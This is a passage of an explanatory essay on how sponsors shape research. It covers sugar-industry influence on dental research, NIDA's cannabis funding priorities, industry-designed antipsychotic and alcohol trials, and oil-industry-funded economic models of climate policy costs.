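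On the other hand, Greulich was speaking to a sugar industry audience, more than a year after Ross had begun building ties with the institute. It is also hard to explain the missing test by the committee's existing views, because the committee had postponed discussing the test until the March workshop, which went well. But the records don't show who left the test out or why, and Kearns and colleagues say it is unclear why the institute considered eating less sugar impractical. The industry clearly shaped how the institute described its plan. It probably also helped the institute leave diet alone, but the evidence doesn't show that the institute would otherwise have tackled diet.

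The institute also had a reasonable case for talking to the industry, because food companies would have had to put any additives into their products. The National Cancer Institute reasoned similarly when it invited tobacco companies to help plan research on a less hazardous cigarette, since they knew the product and would have to make the new version. The companies then used this role to oppose projects that threatened them, such as programmes to help people stop smoking.

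Many of the dental programme's approaches failed. By 1976 dextranase mouth rinses had failed in people, and by 1978 the institute had stopped its trials of phosphates in food because the phosphates didn't work. Sealants and fluoride applied to the teeth did better. A 1980 survey found over 30% less decay in children than in the early 1970s, though 64% of children still had decay. It is hard to say how much of the decline the programme achieved, since public health officials had endorsed water fluoridation before it began.

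O'Connor and Freeborn treat the enzymes and the vaccine as industrial distraction using remedies that never worked. Fluoride did work, but like them it suited the industry because people could use it without eating less sugar. So a sponsor can benefit from promoting a remedy that works, as long as it doesn't reduce sales.

### A drug-abuse institute that studies drug abuse

The National Institute on Drug Abuse (NIDA) is also part of the NIH. NIDA describes its role as supporting research on drugs and drug abuse and advising the public and policymakers on the results. It takes no official position on legalising cannabis. It funds some research on medical uses of cannabis, mostly those that fit its mission, and leaves research on other conditions to other NIH institutes.

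NIDA's priorities matter because it is by far the largest NIH funder of cannabis research. The NIH spent $369 million on more than 785 cannabis projects in 2021 (Balla, Boyle and Dempsey, 2025, *State funding for cannabis research*). NIDA has traditionally spent its share on addiction, cannabis use and its effects.

The best-known breakdown of the grants comes from Jim Hudson's database of 3,269 grants with cannabis-related keywords, described in Crossney (2020), *What the Hellth?!*. It covers more than $1.5 billion awarded between 2000 and 2018, over $1.4 billion of it to researchers in the United States, according to *A bibliometric analysis of the cannabis and cannabinoid research literature*. *Follow the Money*, an article in Filter, an online magazine about drugs, reported that about half the money went to research on harms, 20 times as much as went to medical uses of the plant. Those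 uses would therefore have received about 2.5% of the total.

The 20-to-1 ratio exaggerates the neglect of medicine, because Hudson counted research on isolated cannabinoids, the active compounds in cannabis, separately. A company or hospital that hopes to develop a drug may well prefer a purified compound to a plant whose contents vary. Since 2015 the NIH has had a reporting category for therapeutic research on all cannabinoids, including synthetic ones and those the body makes, according to *NIH-Supported Research on Cannabis, Cannabinoids, and Related Compounds* from NCCIH, its centre for complementary medicine. A count on that basis would presumably give medicine a larger share, but it would be less informative about whether the cannabis that patients buy helps them.

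NIDA also puts harm first when it describes the problem. Its *A new roadmap for cannabis and cannabis policy research* (2025) opens with rising use and with products high in THC, the main intoxicating compound. These are good reasons to study cannabis, but a funder that started from patients who already take it for pain would also have had good reasons, and would probably have funded different studies.

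### How the law made some questions harder to ask

Federal restrictions on research are part of the explanation, along with NIDA's mission. Since 1970 federal law has put cannabis in Schedule I, the category for drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. Researchers who wanted to give it to people needed approval from the Food and Drug Administration and a special registration from the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). For over 50 years they could only use cannabis from one facility at the University of Mississippi, which grew it under contract to NIDA, according to *Neurogenetic and Epigenetic Aspects of Cannabinoids*. Researchers complained about its supply and quality. The DEA began opening the market to other growers in 2021.

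These rules probably held back medical research more than research on harm. Showing that cannabis relieves pain usually takes a trial in which researchers supply the drug. But they can learn a good deal about its harms by following people who already use it, and a long trial designed to make people addicted would be unethical. Cannabis was in Schedule I partly because it had no accepted medical use, and being in Schedule I made it harder to run the trials that could establish one.

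But the law also hindered research on harm. In a published discussion, *Cannabis and the Opioid Crisis*, a speaker from NIDA complained that federal law stopped researchers from obtaining and analysing the products people were buying from dispensaries. NIDA now worries about these strong products.

The rules are loosening. In April 2026 the Justice Department (2026) moved cannabis products with federal drug approval, and those under state medical licences, to the less restrictive Schedule III. A separate proposal to reschedule marijuana was still in a hearing in November, when the DEA filed its final brief (Angell, 2026, *DEA files final brief in cannabis rescheduling hearing*). Rescheduling should make trials easier to run, but they will still need funding. When the NIH asked scientists in 2022 about barriers to cannabis research, the greatest need they reported was more funding.

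Some states have started funding research on other questions. Michigan provided $20 million a year for two years to study whether cannabis could help treat veterans and prevent suicide among them, and Arizona set aside $5 million a year for clinical trials. California has funded research on criminal justice, the economy and the environment. But Balla and colleagues found that only 12 of the 38 states that had legalised cannabis by September 2024 had handed out any research money under their legislation, including Montana, where the money went to nongame wildlife.

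### What cannabis companies sponsor in Canada

Canada legalised cannabis for general use in October 2018, which gave companies a reason to fund research on it. Grundy, Imahori and colleagues (2023), in *Cannabis companies and the sponsorship of scientific research*, searched the disclosure statements of medical papers for 254 names of Canadian cannabis companies and their subsidiaries. They found 156 articles with ties to these companies, 72 of them about cannabis.

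| Topic of the cannabis articles | Articles (of 72) |
|---|---|
| Cannabis as a treatment | 16 |
| Cannabis to reduce harm from opioids and other drugs | 10 |
| Safety and harms of cannabis | 10 |
| Animal studies | 6 |
| Cannabis use and mental health conditions | 4 |
| Treating cannabis addiction | 2 |
| Everything else | 24 |

The 26 articles in the first two rows mostly concern the possible benefits of cannabis. Only 16 articles fall under safety, mental health or addiction, and some of those may have reported reassuring results. This balance is very different from the one Hudson found, although he counted dollars and Grundy and colleagues counted papers.

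The Canadian figures are weaker evidence about sponsorship than they seem. Companies had supported only 42 of the 72 cannabis articles, with grants, staff or free products. The rest were included because an author had some other tie to a company, such as consulting fees. Grundy and colleagues also had no comparison group of Canadian papers without company ties, and didn't check whether the results were favourable. Still, the topics are what one would expect from companies looking for new uses for their product.

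Canadian law also leads researchers to rely on the industry. Because Canada regulates cannabis as a drug, researchers can't run clinical trials with products from ordinary shops, and have to get cannabis made to pharmaceutical standards from the companies. Twelve of the studies in the sample tested a cannabis treatment on people, and seven of these had company support, mostly donated products. The requirement makes independent trials difficult, and means the supply depends on the industry's finances. By late 2022, according to the head of the industry's association, growers had largely stopped funding research because of poor profits and the regulations.

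### An outside interest and a narrow mandate

The sugar industry had to work to get its priorities into the dental institute's plan, and its efforts are documented. The emphasis on harm at the National Institute on Drug Abuse (NIDA) is part of its official mandate, as its name indicates. Rules on conflicts of interest might have kept the foundation's report out of the 1971 call, or at least made the dental institute disclose it. Such rules would not change NIDA's emphasis, because an official who turns down a study of cannabis for arthritis in favour of one on addiction is following the mandate.

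Governments can also pressure researchers directly, which is different from setting the research agenda. *How governments influence public health research* (Senior, Teimouri and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 17 documents and counted 126 ways governments had reportedly done this, including delaying or blocking publication. Most of the documents came from Britain and Australia, and a collection like this can't show how common such pressure is. The balance of NIDA's grants can be explained without it.

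NIDA has a good defence. Someone has to study how cannabis harms people, and the companies that sell it have little reason to. The NIDA speaker said the institute was not biased against medical research and was still the largest funder of basic work on the body's cannabinoid system, which could lead to new treatments. Other institutes could fund cancer or epilepsy research. The speaker added that most NIH projects begin with proposals from scientists, so without good proposals there is nothing to fund.

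That last argument is weaker than it sounds. Grant applications take a lot of work, so scientists won't often propose a trial that seems unlikely to get funding or a legal supply of the drug. As with the tobacco industry's Council, reviewers can be fair even when the applications they receive already lean one way.

The division of labour within the NIH has a similar weakness. Cannabis addiction clearly belongs to NIDA, but the possible medical uses are spread over many institutes. At the cancer institute, cannabis has to compete with the many other things that might help patients. NCCIH has funded studies of lesser-known cannabis compounds for pain and, according to Marijuana Moment, committed $1 million in fiscal 2025 to a centre to help scientists get past the legal obstacles. That is small compared with the $369 million the NIH spent on cannabis research in 2021. How much medical research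 there should be depends on what a fair agenda would look like, but readers of the existing literature should expect to find more about harms than benefits, regardless of which are greater.

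## Clinical trials: choosing the comparison and the outcome

A public institute's mandate affects which subjects researchers study, but a drug company can design the trials it pays for, down to the dose of the rival drug and the date when measurements stop.

In a randomised trial, researchers assign people to treatments by chance. The groups should then be alike at the start, so a large difference between them at the end probably comes from the treatment. Doctors mostly want to know which available treatment will do a patient the most good for the least harm, but a company can run a sound trial, analyse it honestly and still answer an easier question.

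### Five choices that can favour a sponsor

| Choice | Example | What a reader may wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo instead of the best rival | A new antidepressant beats a dummy pill, though doctors already have several that work | It is better than what patients take now |
| Unsuitable dose of the rival | A trial caps the rival at 15 mg a day when 20 mg works best | The rival is a weaker drug |
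| Non-inferiority design | A new drug passes if it keeps just over 60% of the rival's effect | The two drugs are equally good |
| Surrogate endpoint | A few weeks of moderate drinking raise "good" cholesterol | Moderate drinking prevents heart attacks |
| Short follow-up | A trial of daily drinking ends before most of the cancers it might cause would appear | Daily drinking doesn't cause cancer |

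A surrogate endpoint is a measurement used in place of the outcome patients care about. Researchers like surrogates because they are quick and cheap to measure. *Alcohol Consumption and Cardiovascular Disease Risk* explains that most randomised evidence on moderate drinking comes from short trials of risk factors such as cholesterol, because long trials of heart disease are difficult and expensive. But *1–2 Drinks Per Day Affect Lipoprotein Composition after 3 Weeks* warns that better cholesterol may not mean less disease. Some antiarrhythmic drugs, for example, reduced irregular heartbeats, a surrogate endpoint, but turned out to be deadly.

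A non-inferiority trial tests only that a new drug is not worse than its comparator by more than a margin the researchers chose in advance, whereas an ordinary "superiority" trial tests whether it is better. Suppose the older drug lowers a symptom score by 20 points, and the margin lets the new drug lose 40% of that effect. The new drug passes if the trial can rule out an effect smaller than 12 points. With enough patients, a drug that lowers the score by 16 points would pass, although it is a fifth weaker. If a third drug were then tested against one that had only just passed, it could pass by the same rule with an effect of little more than 7 points.

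A wide margin also saves money because the trial needs fewer patients. If the two drugs are equally effective, doubling the margin cuts the number needed to a quarter. There are good reasons to run such trials, since a slightly weaker drug may be worth having if it is cheaper or has milder side effects. Deciding how much weaker is acceptable requires medical judgement, and in a company's trial the company may make that decision.

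### How each antipsychotic beat the others

The best-known evidence on these choices comes from trials of schizophrenia drugs. In *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, Heres, Davis and colleagues (2006) collected 42 reports of trials that compared newer antipsychotics with one another. Drug companies had sponsored 33 of them. The researchers took the abstracts of 30 company-sponsored trials, replaced the drug names with "Drug A" and "Drug B", and hid the doses. Two doctors who didn't know who had sponsored each trial then rated which drug each abstract favoured.

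The sponsor's drug came out ahead in 27 of the 30 reports, and the two doctors who judged them agreed every time on which drug had won. When Heres and colleagues grouped comparisons of the same two drugs by sponsor, 18 of 21 reports favoured the sponsor's product, so which drug came out ahead could depend on which manufacturer had paid for the study.

The 90% figure overstates how decisive these wins were. The doctors used a six-point scale with no midpoint, and a score of four counted as a win even though it meant the drugs were about equal, with minor advantages for the sponsor's. The doctors were also rating abstracts, where wording matters as well as results. Heres and colleagues found that some reports described favourable results in detail and mentioned unfavourable ones only in a brief sentence at the end. Such reporting contributes to the 90%, along with any effect of the trial designs.

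Two of the researchers then read the full reports, looking for features that could have helped the sponsor, of which dose was the clearest. By the mid-1990s, studies had suggested that risperidone worked best at 4 to 8 mg a day, and that higher doses caused more movement problems without working better. Yet some trials allowed up to 12 mg. Risperidone's manufacturer used 2 to 6 mg in some of its trials, while competitors consistently used higher doses. Other trials capped olanzapine at 15 mg, below its most effective dose, or gave patients with hard-to-treat illness an average of less than 400 mg of clozapine a day, although evidence supported 600 mg or more.

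Some other features are easy to miss. Doctors have to build up the dose of risperidone in steps but can start olanzapine at full strength, so in a short trial risperidone has less time to work. Risperidone had also been on sale for more than five years when some of its newer rivals arrived, so trials that used it as the comparator could include patients who had already tried it without success. Few reports said whether the researchers had excluded them. Heres and colleagues also question trials in which a company compares weight gain on a drug known to cause little with weight gain on one that very probably causes a lot.

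They did not think the sponsors had set out to mislead anyone, and most of the problems were subtle. They also could not show that any particular choice had changed a result, because that would require repeating the trial with only that feature corrected.

Unpublished trials are another possible explanation for the sponsors' 27 wins and 3 losses in print. If the drugs were really equal and the trials fair, sponsors should have lost about half, so companies would have had to withhold about 24 losing trials. Some withholding is plausible, since *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality*, a review of 30 earlier studies, found that company-funded research was less likely to be published. But withholding eight of every nine losses is a lot, so it seems likely that design and wording also contributed to the result.

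Publicly funded trials also face disputes about dose. The NIH paid for CATIE, a large comparison of antipsychotics, according to Patient Care's *Old or new schizophrenia treatments modestly effective*. Fewer patients stopped taking olanzapine than the other drugs, but critics attributed this to a generous dose. MDedge's *CATIE's surprises* reports that patients typically took about 20 mg of olanzapine a day, while the typical dose of ziprasidone was 30% below the equivalent. The NIH had no drug to sell, so its sponsorship can't explain the mismatch. Choosing fair doses is hard, and some doses that look deliberately unfair in companies' trials may be mistakes, but mistakes alone wouldn't consistently favour the sponsor's drug.

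Pooling the trials helps somewhat. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* combined 78 studies with 13,558 participants and found that olanzapine was more effective than risperidone and quetiapine, and risperidone more effective than quetiapine. This order is consistent, unlike the circular one in Heres and colleagues' title. But pooling only cancels out biases that run in opposite directions. If every competitor gives risperidone at too high a dose, and together they run more trials than its manufacturer does, the average will still be biased against risperidone.

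Antipsychotics may also be an extreme case. A 2010 analysis of antidepressants compared trials of the same drugs with and without their makers' backing, and found that patients were 1.07 times as likely to respond to a drug when the trial's funder had a stake in it. The University of New Mexico lists the analysis under a title that calls the effect of sponsorship "modest". It measured patients' responses rather than what abstracts concluded, which may partly explain why the effect was so much smaller than for antipsychotics.

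### The rival's drug without the rival

Companies usually run their trials alone. *Industry sponsorship and selection of comparators in randomized clinical trials* (Lathyris et al., 2010) examined 577 randomised trials registered in 2006 and involving the 15 companies that sponsored the most trials. Of these, 82% had only one industry sponsor. A sole sponsor may still have tested its drug against a competitor's, since it can buy the competitor's pills without the competitor's help. But Akl and Khamis cite an overview of trials from 2006 in which most industry-funded trials compared the drug with a placebo, a different dose of the same drug, or another of the company's own products.

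Head-to-head trials, which compare two or more active treatments, are the natural remedy, but companies pay for most of those too. In *Head-to-head randomized trials are mostly industry sponsored*, Flacco, Manzoli and colleagues (2015) took a random half of the randomised trials published in 2011 and identified 319 head-to-head trials with at least 100 participants. Companies had funded 182 of the 319, and those 182 trials included 82% of the participants.

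Of the 319 trials, 78% compared products from different companies, but only three had support from the owners of two competing drugs. So trials often included a rival's drug without involving the people who knew most about how to use it. That makes the dosing problems in the antipsychotic trials easier to understand. Heres and colleagues suggest asking the competitor to recommend a dose range and a schedule for building up to it.

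Flacco and colleagues called a result favourable if, on at least one main outcome, the experimental treatment was significantly better than the comparator, or close enough to it in a trial designed to show that. Results were favourable in 68% of superiority trials and 88% of non-inferiority and equivalence trials. Companies funded 57 of the non-inferiority and equivalence trials, and 55 of those had favourable results.

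Companies funded 57 of the 85 trials. Of the other 28, 20 (71%) had favourable results, which suggests that the design doesn't guarantee a win. That is a small group, and it includes trials that didn't report who funded them. Still, more than a quarter of them failed, while the companies' trials almost never did. The companies may have chosen wider margins, enrolled enough patients to avoid failing by chance, or known which drugs would pass. Flacco and colleagues found that industry funding was associated with 2.8 times the odds of a favourable result even after they adjusted for design and sample size, but they did not compare the margins.

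Those trials are now 15 years old, and companies have since become less dominant in at least one area. *Design, reporting, and research focus of neurology and psychiatry drug trials (2020–2023)*, a registry study from July 2026, reports that industry's share of trials in these fields fell from 45% in 2002 to 27% in 2023, while universities' share doubled to 41%. Companies were still the main sponsors in phases 1 to 3, the stages a drug normally goes through before approval. Counting trials can also understate companies' role. In Flacco and colleagues' sample, companies paid for 57% of the trials, but those trials enrolled 82% of the participants.

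### The trial of a daily drink

The planners of one major trial, the Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health trial, discussed its design with the companies that would pay for it, and there is a public record of those discussions. The trial was meant to settle whether a daily drink protects the heart, and a randomised trial was a sensible way to find out because the existing evidence was mixed. In many older studies, light drinkers had less heart disease than people who didn't drink. But some of these studies counted former drinkers as abstainers, and people often give up alcohol because they are ill. Mitchell, Lesch and McCambridge (2020), in *Alcohol Industry Involvement in the Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health Trial*, note that more rigorous studies find less benefit or none.

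ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health Trial* describes a plan to assign about 7,800 people aged 50 or over, all at raised risk of heart disease, either to drink about 15 grams of alcohol a day (roughly one drink) or to abstain, for an average of six years. The National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism (NIAAA), part of the NIH, promised $20 million. MDLinx's *NIH withdrawal from controversial trial leaves the question* reports that another $67.7 million was to come from Anheuser-Busch InBev, Carlsberg, Diageo, Heineken and Pernod Ricard. Mitchell and colleagues put the total cost at $100 million, so the companies were to pay about two-thirds of it. Their money went through a foundation that raises private funds for the NIH.

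Enrolment began on 5 February 2018. In March the New York Times reported that the researchers and officials had courted the alcohol industry, and the NIH director ordered an investigation. The trial had 105 participants when the NIH suspended it on 10 May (Diagnostic and Interventional Cardiology, 2018). Anheuser-Busch InBev then withdrew the $15 million it had promised (Williams, *Anheuser-Busch Won't Fund Controversial NIH Alcohol Study*). The NIH ended the trial on 15 June, after its advisory council voted unanimously to stop it (Scientific American).

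### Harms that the alcohol trial could have missed

The trial's primary endpoint, the main outcome on which it would succeed or fail, was a composite, a single count of several kinds of event, and it left out heart failure. Outside reviewers consulted by the NIH warned that the trial "could show benefits while missing harms". In a hypothetical case where a daily drink prevented 30 heart attacks and caused 40 non-fatal cases of heart failure, the primary endpoint would show 30 fewer events among the drinkers, though researchers might still notice the heart failure elsewhere in the data.

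The reviewers also said that the trial had too few patients and too little follow-up to assess cancer properly. Suppose, again using invented numbers, that 300 of the 3,900 abstainers would develop cancer within six years, and that a daily drink raises the risk by 5%, causing 15 extra cases among the drinkers. Chance alone would typically make the two groups differ by about 24 cases. The trial would need roughly ten times as many people for an effect of that size to be two standard errors from zero, and more still if some of the extra cancers took longer than six years to appear. The likely finding would be "no significant harm", as in the earlier example of the small trial of a harmful product.

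For a cancer that affects a few per cent of people, a 5% increase matters a great deal across a population, and readers would probably have taken such a finding as reassurance. One of the researchers had told the companies in advance that "one of the important findings will be showing that moderate drinking is safe", but the trial could not have shown that.

### What the investigators found

NIH (2018) published its official report on the investigation in December, listing three main findings from the advisory working group. First, NIAAA staff had early and frequent contact with the alcohol industry, which called into question whether they had planned the study impartially. Second, they worked so closely with the eventual lead investigator that they "effectively" steered the funding to him. He and one or two colleagues had advised on the funding announcement while officials were writing it.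 Third, the trial might have lacked the statistical power to detect harms, which, together with the other problems, cast doubt on whether its results would be credible.

Most of the criticism of the $100m alcohol trial concerns how officials behaved. The working group's report lists the design last among its reasons for stopping the trial, so a better endpoint might not have saved it. But the officials' behaviour and the design were connected, because the companies would pay only if they liked the plan. Dyer (2018), in *$100m alcohol study is cancelled amid pro-industry "bias"*, reports that government scientists told executives the trial could supply the evidence needed to recommend alcohol "as part of a healthy diet". The working group concluded that some staff dealings with the industry appeared to "intentionally bias the framing of the scientific premise" towards finding a benefit.

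Mitchell and colleagues reviewed the emails that the working group released and found that the researchers had made first contact, approaching Diageo in 2013. The companies and their trade bodies then asked about nearly every part of the design, including whether breast cancer would be a secondary outcome and whether the trial would exclude women with a family history of it. One executive suggested narrowing the age range. However, the list of topics the companies raised does not include heart failure, and the account does not show that any company asked to leave it out. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that officials, researchers and executives produced the biased design together.

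This is an unusual kind of agenda-setting because the sponsor hardly needed to ask for anything. Officials admitted that the trial was very unlikely to go ahead without industry money, so the researchers had a reason to propose a question the industry would want answered. The lead researchers stand by the scientific integrity of their decisions, and they may well have believed in the benefits of moderate drinking before any company was involved. If so, selection also played a part, since the industry's money supported researchers who already held a view that suited it.

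### A publicly funded trial of the same question

Stopping the trial left its question unanswered. In 2025 an expert committee reviewed the evidence on moderate drinking, and none of its conclusions reached high certainty. The National Academies' *New Report Reviews Evidence on Moderate Alcohol Consumption and Health Impacts* explains that high certainty is unlikely without a randomised trial.

Researchers in Spain are now running an alcohol trial with money from the European Research Council. *A large randomized trial assessing alcohol cessation versus moderation on clinical events* (Martínez-González, Barbería-Latasa and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to assign more than 10,000 regular drinkers to four years of coaching, either to give up alcohol or to drink moderately, preferably red wine with meals. The primary endpoint includes deaths from any cause, cardiovascular events, invasive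 cancer, cirrhosis, diabetes, depression, dementia, and serious injuries and infections, so an extra cancer in the moderation group would count against moderate drinking in the main result.

But some of the features that looked suspicious in the American trial appear here too. The Spanish trial is shorter, at four years, and the researchers acknowledge that this may be too short to detect effects on cancer. They hope to find funding to follow participants for ten years. It is also a non-inferiority trial, in which moderate drinking passes if it is not much worse than abstinence, so anything that makes the groups look alike helps it pass. The groups would look more alike if participants ignored their coaching, as the researchers recognise, or if the trial counted many events that a little wine doesn't affect. These features don't mean the trial is slanted, but they show that a short follow-up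 or a lenient design isn't good evidence that a sponsor influenced a trial.

### The case for letting companies choose

The simplest defence of company trials is that somebody has to pay for them. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for planning trials, gives one estimate of the median cost to industry of a phase 3 trial, the large final test before approval, as $21.4 million. Trials funded by Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Research cost about £1.3 million on average. A company that wants to sell a drug should pay to show that it works, and companies tend to run trials competently. The nine antipsychotic trials without company funding in Heres and colleagues' review had between nine and 113 patients per group, and trials that small often miss real differences.

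Regulators also shape trial designs. In the United States, a company generally has to show that its drug works, not that it beats drugs already on sale. Comparing the drug with a placebo is often the clearest way to do this, because when two active drugs do equally well in a trial without a placebo group, it can be hard to tell whether both worked or both failed. Regulators also accept some surrogate outcomes, such as blood pressure. A company that follows these rules is hardly rigging its trials, but it is free to do more than they require, and the rules don't justify giving a competitor's drug at the wrong dose.

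Companies can also say that they win trials because they choose the right drugs to test. By the time a drug reaches a large trial, its maker has years of data on it and has dropped many weaker candidates. A competently managed company should therefore have a high success rate, and one that lost half its trials would be wasting money and exposing patients to poor drugs.

This reply is strong when the comparator is a placebo, but weaker for the antipsychotics, because olanzapine and risperidone can't both be the better drug overall. But if one controls symptoms better and the other causes less weight gain, each maker can correctly predict a win by choosing the outcome that favors its drug. So the concern about agenda-setting remains even when companies predict results well, because that foresight lets them pick the comparisons that suit them.

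### Which designs decide the answer

Heres and colleagues invoke the "uncertainty principle", by which researchers should enrol patients in a trial only when substantially unsure which treatment is better. The same principle helps to show whether a sponsor has only narrowed the question or has largely chosen the answer. The sponsor has done the latter if the winner would be obvious to an independent expert who read the trial's plan before it started.

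Placebo trials usually pass this test. Many drugs fail against placebo, so a success is informative, even if it doesn't give doctors the comparison they most need. Trials that measure surrogate outcomes mostly pass too. Nobody knows whether a drug lowers blood pressure until someone tries it. People go wrong later, when they assume that a drug that lowers blood pressure must also prevent strokes.

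How hard a non-inferiority trial is to pass depends on its margin. A trial with a narrow margin can be more demanding than a superiority trial and can require more patients. If the margin lets a drug lose nearly 40% of the comparator's effect, most drugs that work reasonably well will pass, provided the trial is large enough.

A short follow-up can be long enough to detect a benefit but too short to detect a harm. The alcohol trial could have gone either way on heart attacks, so its sponsors risked an unfavorable result. On cancer, an expert could have predicted "no significant difference" from the number of participants and the length of the trial alone, whether or not a daily drink causes cancer. Leaving heart failure out of the primary endpoint limited the trial even more, because no number of heart failure cases could then have changed the primary result.

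Giving a rival drug at the wrong dose comes closest to deciding a trial's result in advance. Readers can see what the comparison was and what is missing when a drug beats a placebo, but if they read that olanzapine beat risperidone, they will think they have learned which drug is better, when the trial may have shown only that olanzapine beats too much risperidone. The report gives the dose, but it takes a specialist to see that it's wrong. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting trials, recommends that researchers state exactly what the funder did, partly so that readers can judge whether the comparator was relevant. The alcohol trial's website and public registry entry didn't even name the five companies.

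## Climate policy: economic models that counted costs and left out benefits

The sponsor of an economic forecast can choose the scenario, including which policy to price, just as a company that pays for a drug trial can choose the rival drug and its dose. From the early 1990s, the American oil industry paid economists to estimate the cost of limiting greenhouse gas emissions. The economists said far less about the value of the avoided damage from warming and the cleaner air that the limits would bring.

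*Weaponizing economics* (Franta, 2021) follows this work through three decades of American climate policy. Franta, a historian, has also served as a consulting expert in climate lawsuits. One of the paper's main sources is Paul Bernstein, an economist who ran many of the models.

### Estimates for one policy after another

In 1991 the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main trade association, commissioned a study from the consulting firm Charles River Associates. Its author, David Montgomery, concluded that cutting carbon dioxide emissions by 20% would require a tax of $200 per ton of carbon and would shrink national output by 1.7% by 2020. He also claimed that the cuts would bring no benefits before 2100 and that the damage from warming would never exceed 0.5% of output. According to Franta, he had little evidence for this.

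Montgomery and his colleagues went on to price most of the big climate proposals of the next two decades.

| Year | Policy | Estimated cost | Use and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | President Clinton's energy tax | $73 billion of output and nearly 400,000 jobs by 1998 | The Petroleum Institute presented it at a press conference; the tax died in the Senate |
| 1997 | A treaty limiting rich countries' emissions | Twice the Clinton administration's figure | Senator Chuck Hagel cited the firm in proposing a resolution against the treaty |
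| 1998 | The Kyoto Protocol, the treaty that resulted | $100 billion a year, ten times the administration's figure | Senators quoted the firm; the United States never ratified the treaty |
| 2005 | The second McCain-Lieberman bill to cap emissions | 1.3 million jobs in 2020 | Senator James Inhofe quoted it; the bill lost 60 to 38 |
| 2009 | The Waxman-Markey bill to cap emissions | 2.3 to 2.7 million jobs a year | A member of the House quoted it; the bill died in the Senate |

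Franta names the Petroleum Institute as the client for the first three of these studies, but no client for the last two. He credits the firm with a key role in all these defeats. His claim is hard to test because the industry was also campaigning in other ways. In 1993 its coalition spent millions of dollars threatening the re-election of Democratic senators in swing states, and in 1997 it launched a $13 million media campaign.

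The 1991 Charles River Associates report disclosed who had paid for it, but people who quoted the firm's reports often left out the funding. In a 1992 letter to the New York Times, a Petroleum Institute executive described the firm only as "an economics research organization".

### How the models turned less carbon into lost jobs

For the 1997 study, the economists first projected that, without any policy, emissions in rich countries would grow by about 60% by 2030. They then chose a lower path, such as returning to 1990 levels by 2010 and staying there. The gap between the two paths was the required cut in each year.

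They assumed that people would make these cuts mostly by using less energy, and estimated how far prices would have to rise for that to happen. The estimate depended on "elasticities of substitution", which describe how readily businesses replace energy with labour or machinery when energy gets more expensive. The resulting carbon price was $200 to $350 per ton of carbon in 2010, rising to $430 to $580 in 2030. (A ton of carbon makes about 3.7 tons of carbon dioxide, so $200 per ton of carbon is about $55 per ton of carbon dioxide, the unit in most later studies.) Finally, they used the higher prices to estimate losses in output and jobs.

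The models included clean energy only as a ceiling on the price. The economists assumed that an unlimited supply of it would always cost six times as much as fossil fuel, or four times in an optimistic case. They also assumed that the economy was already running as efficiently as it could, so any limit on emissions would impose a cost. Bernstein told Franta he thinks the Petroleum Institute knew this, and so knew that the models would produce the results it wanted. If so, it didn't need to press anyone to change a number. It selected economists whose usual method suited it and set their agenda by asking only about costs.

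A study's conclusions can depend heavily on which question the researchers choose. Suppose a country has to cut its emissions by 100 million tons. Power stations can cut them for $20 a ton and factories for $300 a ton, and each ton cut avoids $50 of climate damage.

| Policy | Cost | Damage avoided | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power stations and factories each make half the cuts | $16 billion | $5 billion | Loss of $11 billion |
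| Factories may pay power stations to make their cuts for them | $2 billion | $5 billion | Gain of $3 billion |

If a client asks an economist what each policy costs, the correct answers are $16 billion for the first and $2 billion for the second. A reader would not learn from either figure that the country could come out $3 billion ahead, because an economist who counts only costs can never report a gain.

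### The 2017 study of American emissions rules

By 2017 Montgomery and Bernstein were working with another firm, NERA Economic Consulting. The American Council for Capital Formation, a group that opposes much regulation, commissioned them to study the cost of emissions rules, with support from an energy institute at the US Chamber of Commerce. In the resulting report, *Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Regulations On the Industrial Sector*, Bernstein, Montgomery and colleagues (2017) thank staff from both organisations for "helping with the study design".

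Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, the United States pledged to cut its emissions to 26–28% below 2005 levels by 2025, but existing policies would not achieve this. Bernstein and colleagues used five scenarios to estimate the cost of closing the gap and then continuing towards an 80% cut by 2050.

In the core scenario, industry, electricity, transport and the rest of the economy each had a separate cap and could not trade with one another. Power stations had to do only what President Obama's Clean Power Plan already required, so manufacturers had to cut their emissions by 38% from the 2005 level by 2025. As in the invented example, the cuts fell where they were expensive. The last ton cut in 2025 cost $330 in industry and nothing in electricity. NRDC's *Chamber Inflates Costs, Ignores Benefits of Climate Action* accuses the sponsors of deliberately designing the scenario this way. Bernstein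 and colleagues acknowledged that the allocation was "suboptimal", but they had a reason for it. The Obama administration was regulating one sector at a time because a broader carbon price would have needed a new law.

The fifth scenario let all the sectors trade, but also kept a set of rules on energy efficiency, fuel economy and renewable power.

| Loss compared with no new policy | Core scenario, 2025 | With trading, 2025 | Core scenario, 2040 | With trading, 2040 |
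|---|---|---|---|---|
| National output | $250 billion | $110 billion | $2.9 trillion | $950 billion |
| Manufacturing jobs | 440,000 | 12,000 | 3.1 million | 430,000 |
| All industrial jobs | 1.1 million | 200,000 | 6.5 million | 1.7 million |
| All jobs | 2.7 million | 2.3 million | 31.6 million | 8.7 million |
| Income per household | $160 | $1,250 | $7,000 | $2,400 |

Trading almost eliminates the loss of manufacturing jobs in 2025 and cuts the loss of output in 2040 by two-thirds. It makes much less difference to total jobs in 2025, and households lose more that year with trading than without it, probably because of the extra rules. That may be why the report's summary says trading would lower the overall cost by only 11% in present value, which gives less weight to later years.

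None of the five scenarios modeled an economy-wide carbon price alone, even though Bernstein and colleagues described mandates as an inefficient way to cut emissions. Ward and Bowen (2020), in *An analysis of the Trump Administration's economic and policy arguments for withdrawal*, note that Chen and Hafstead had already estimated in 2016 that such a policy, with a tax of about $21 a ton, could meet the 2025 target at a cost of 0.26% of output over nine years. The core scenario projected a loss of 1.1% of output in 2025 alone.

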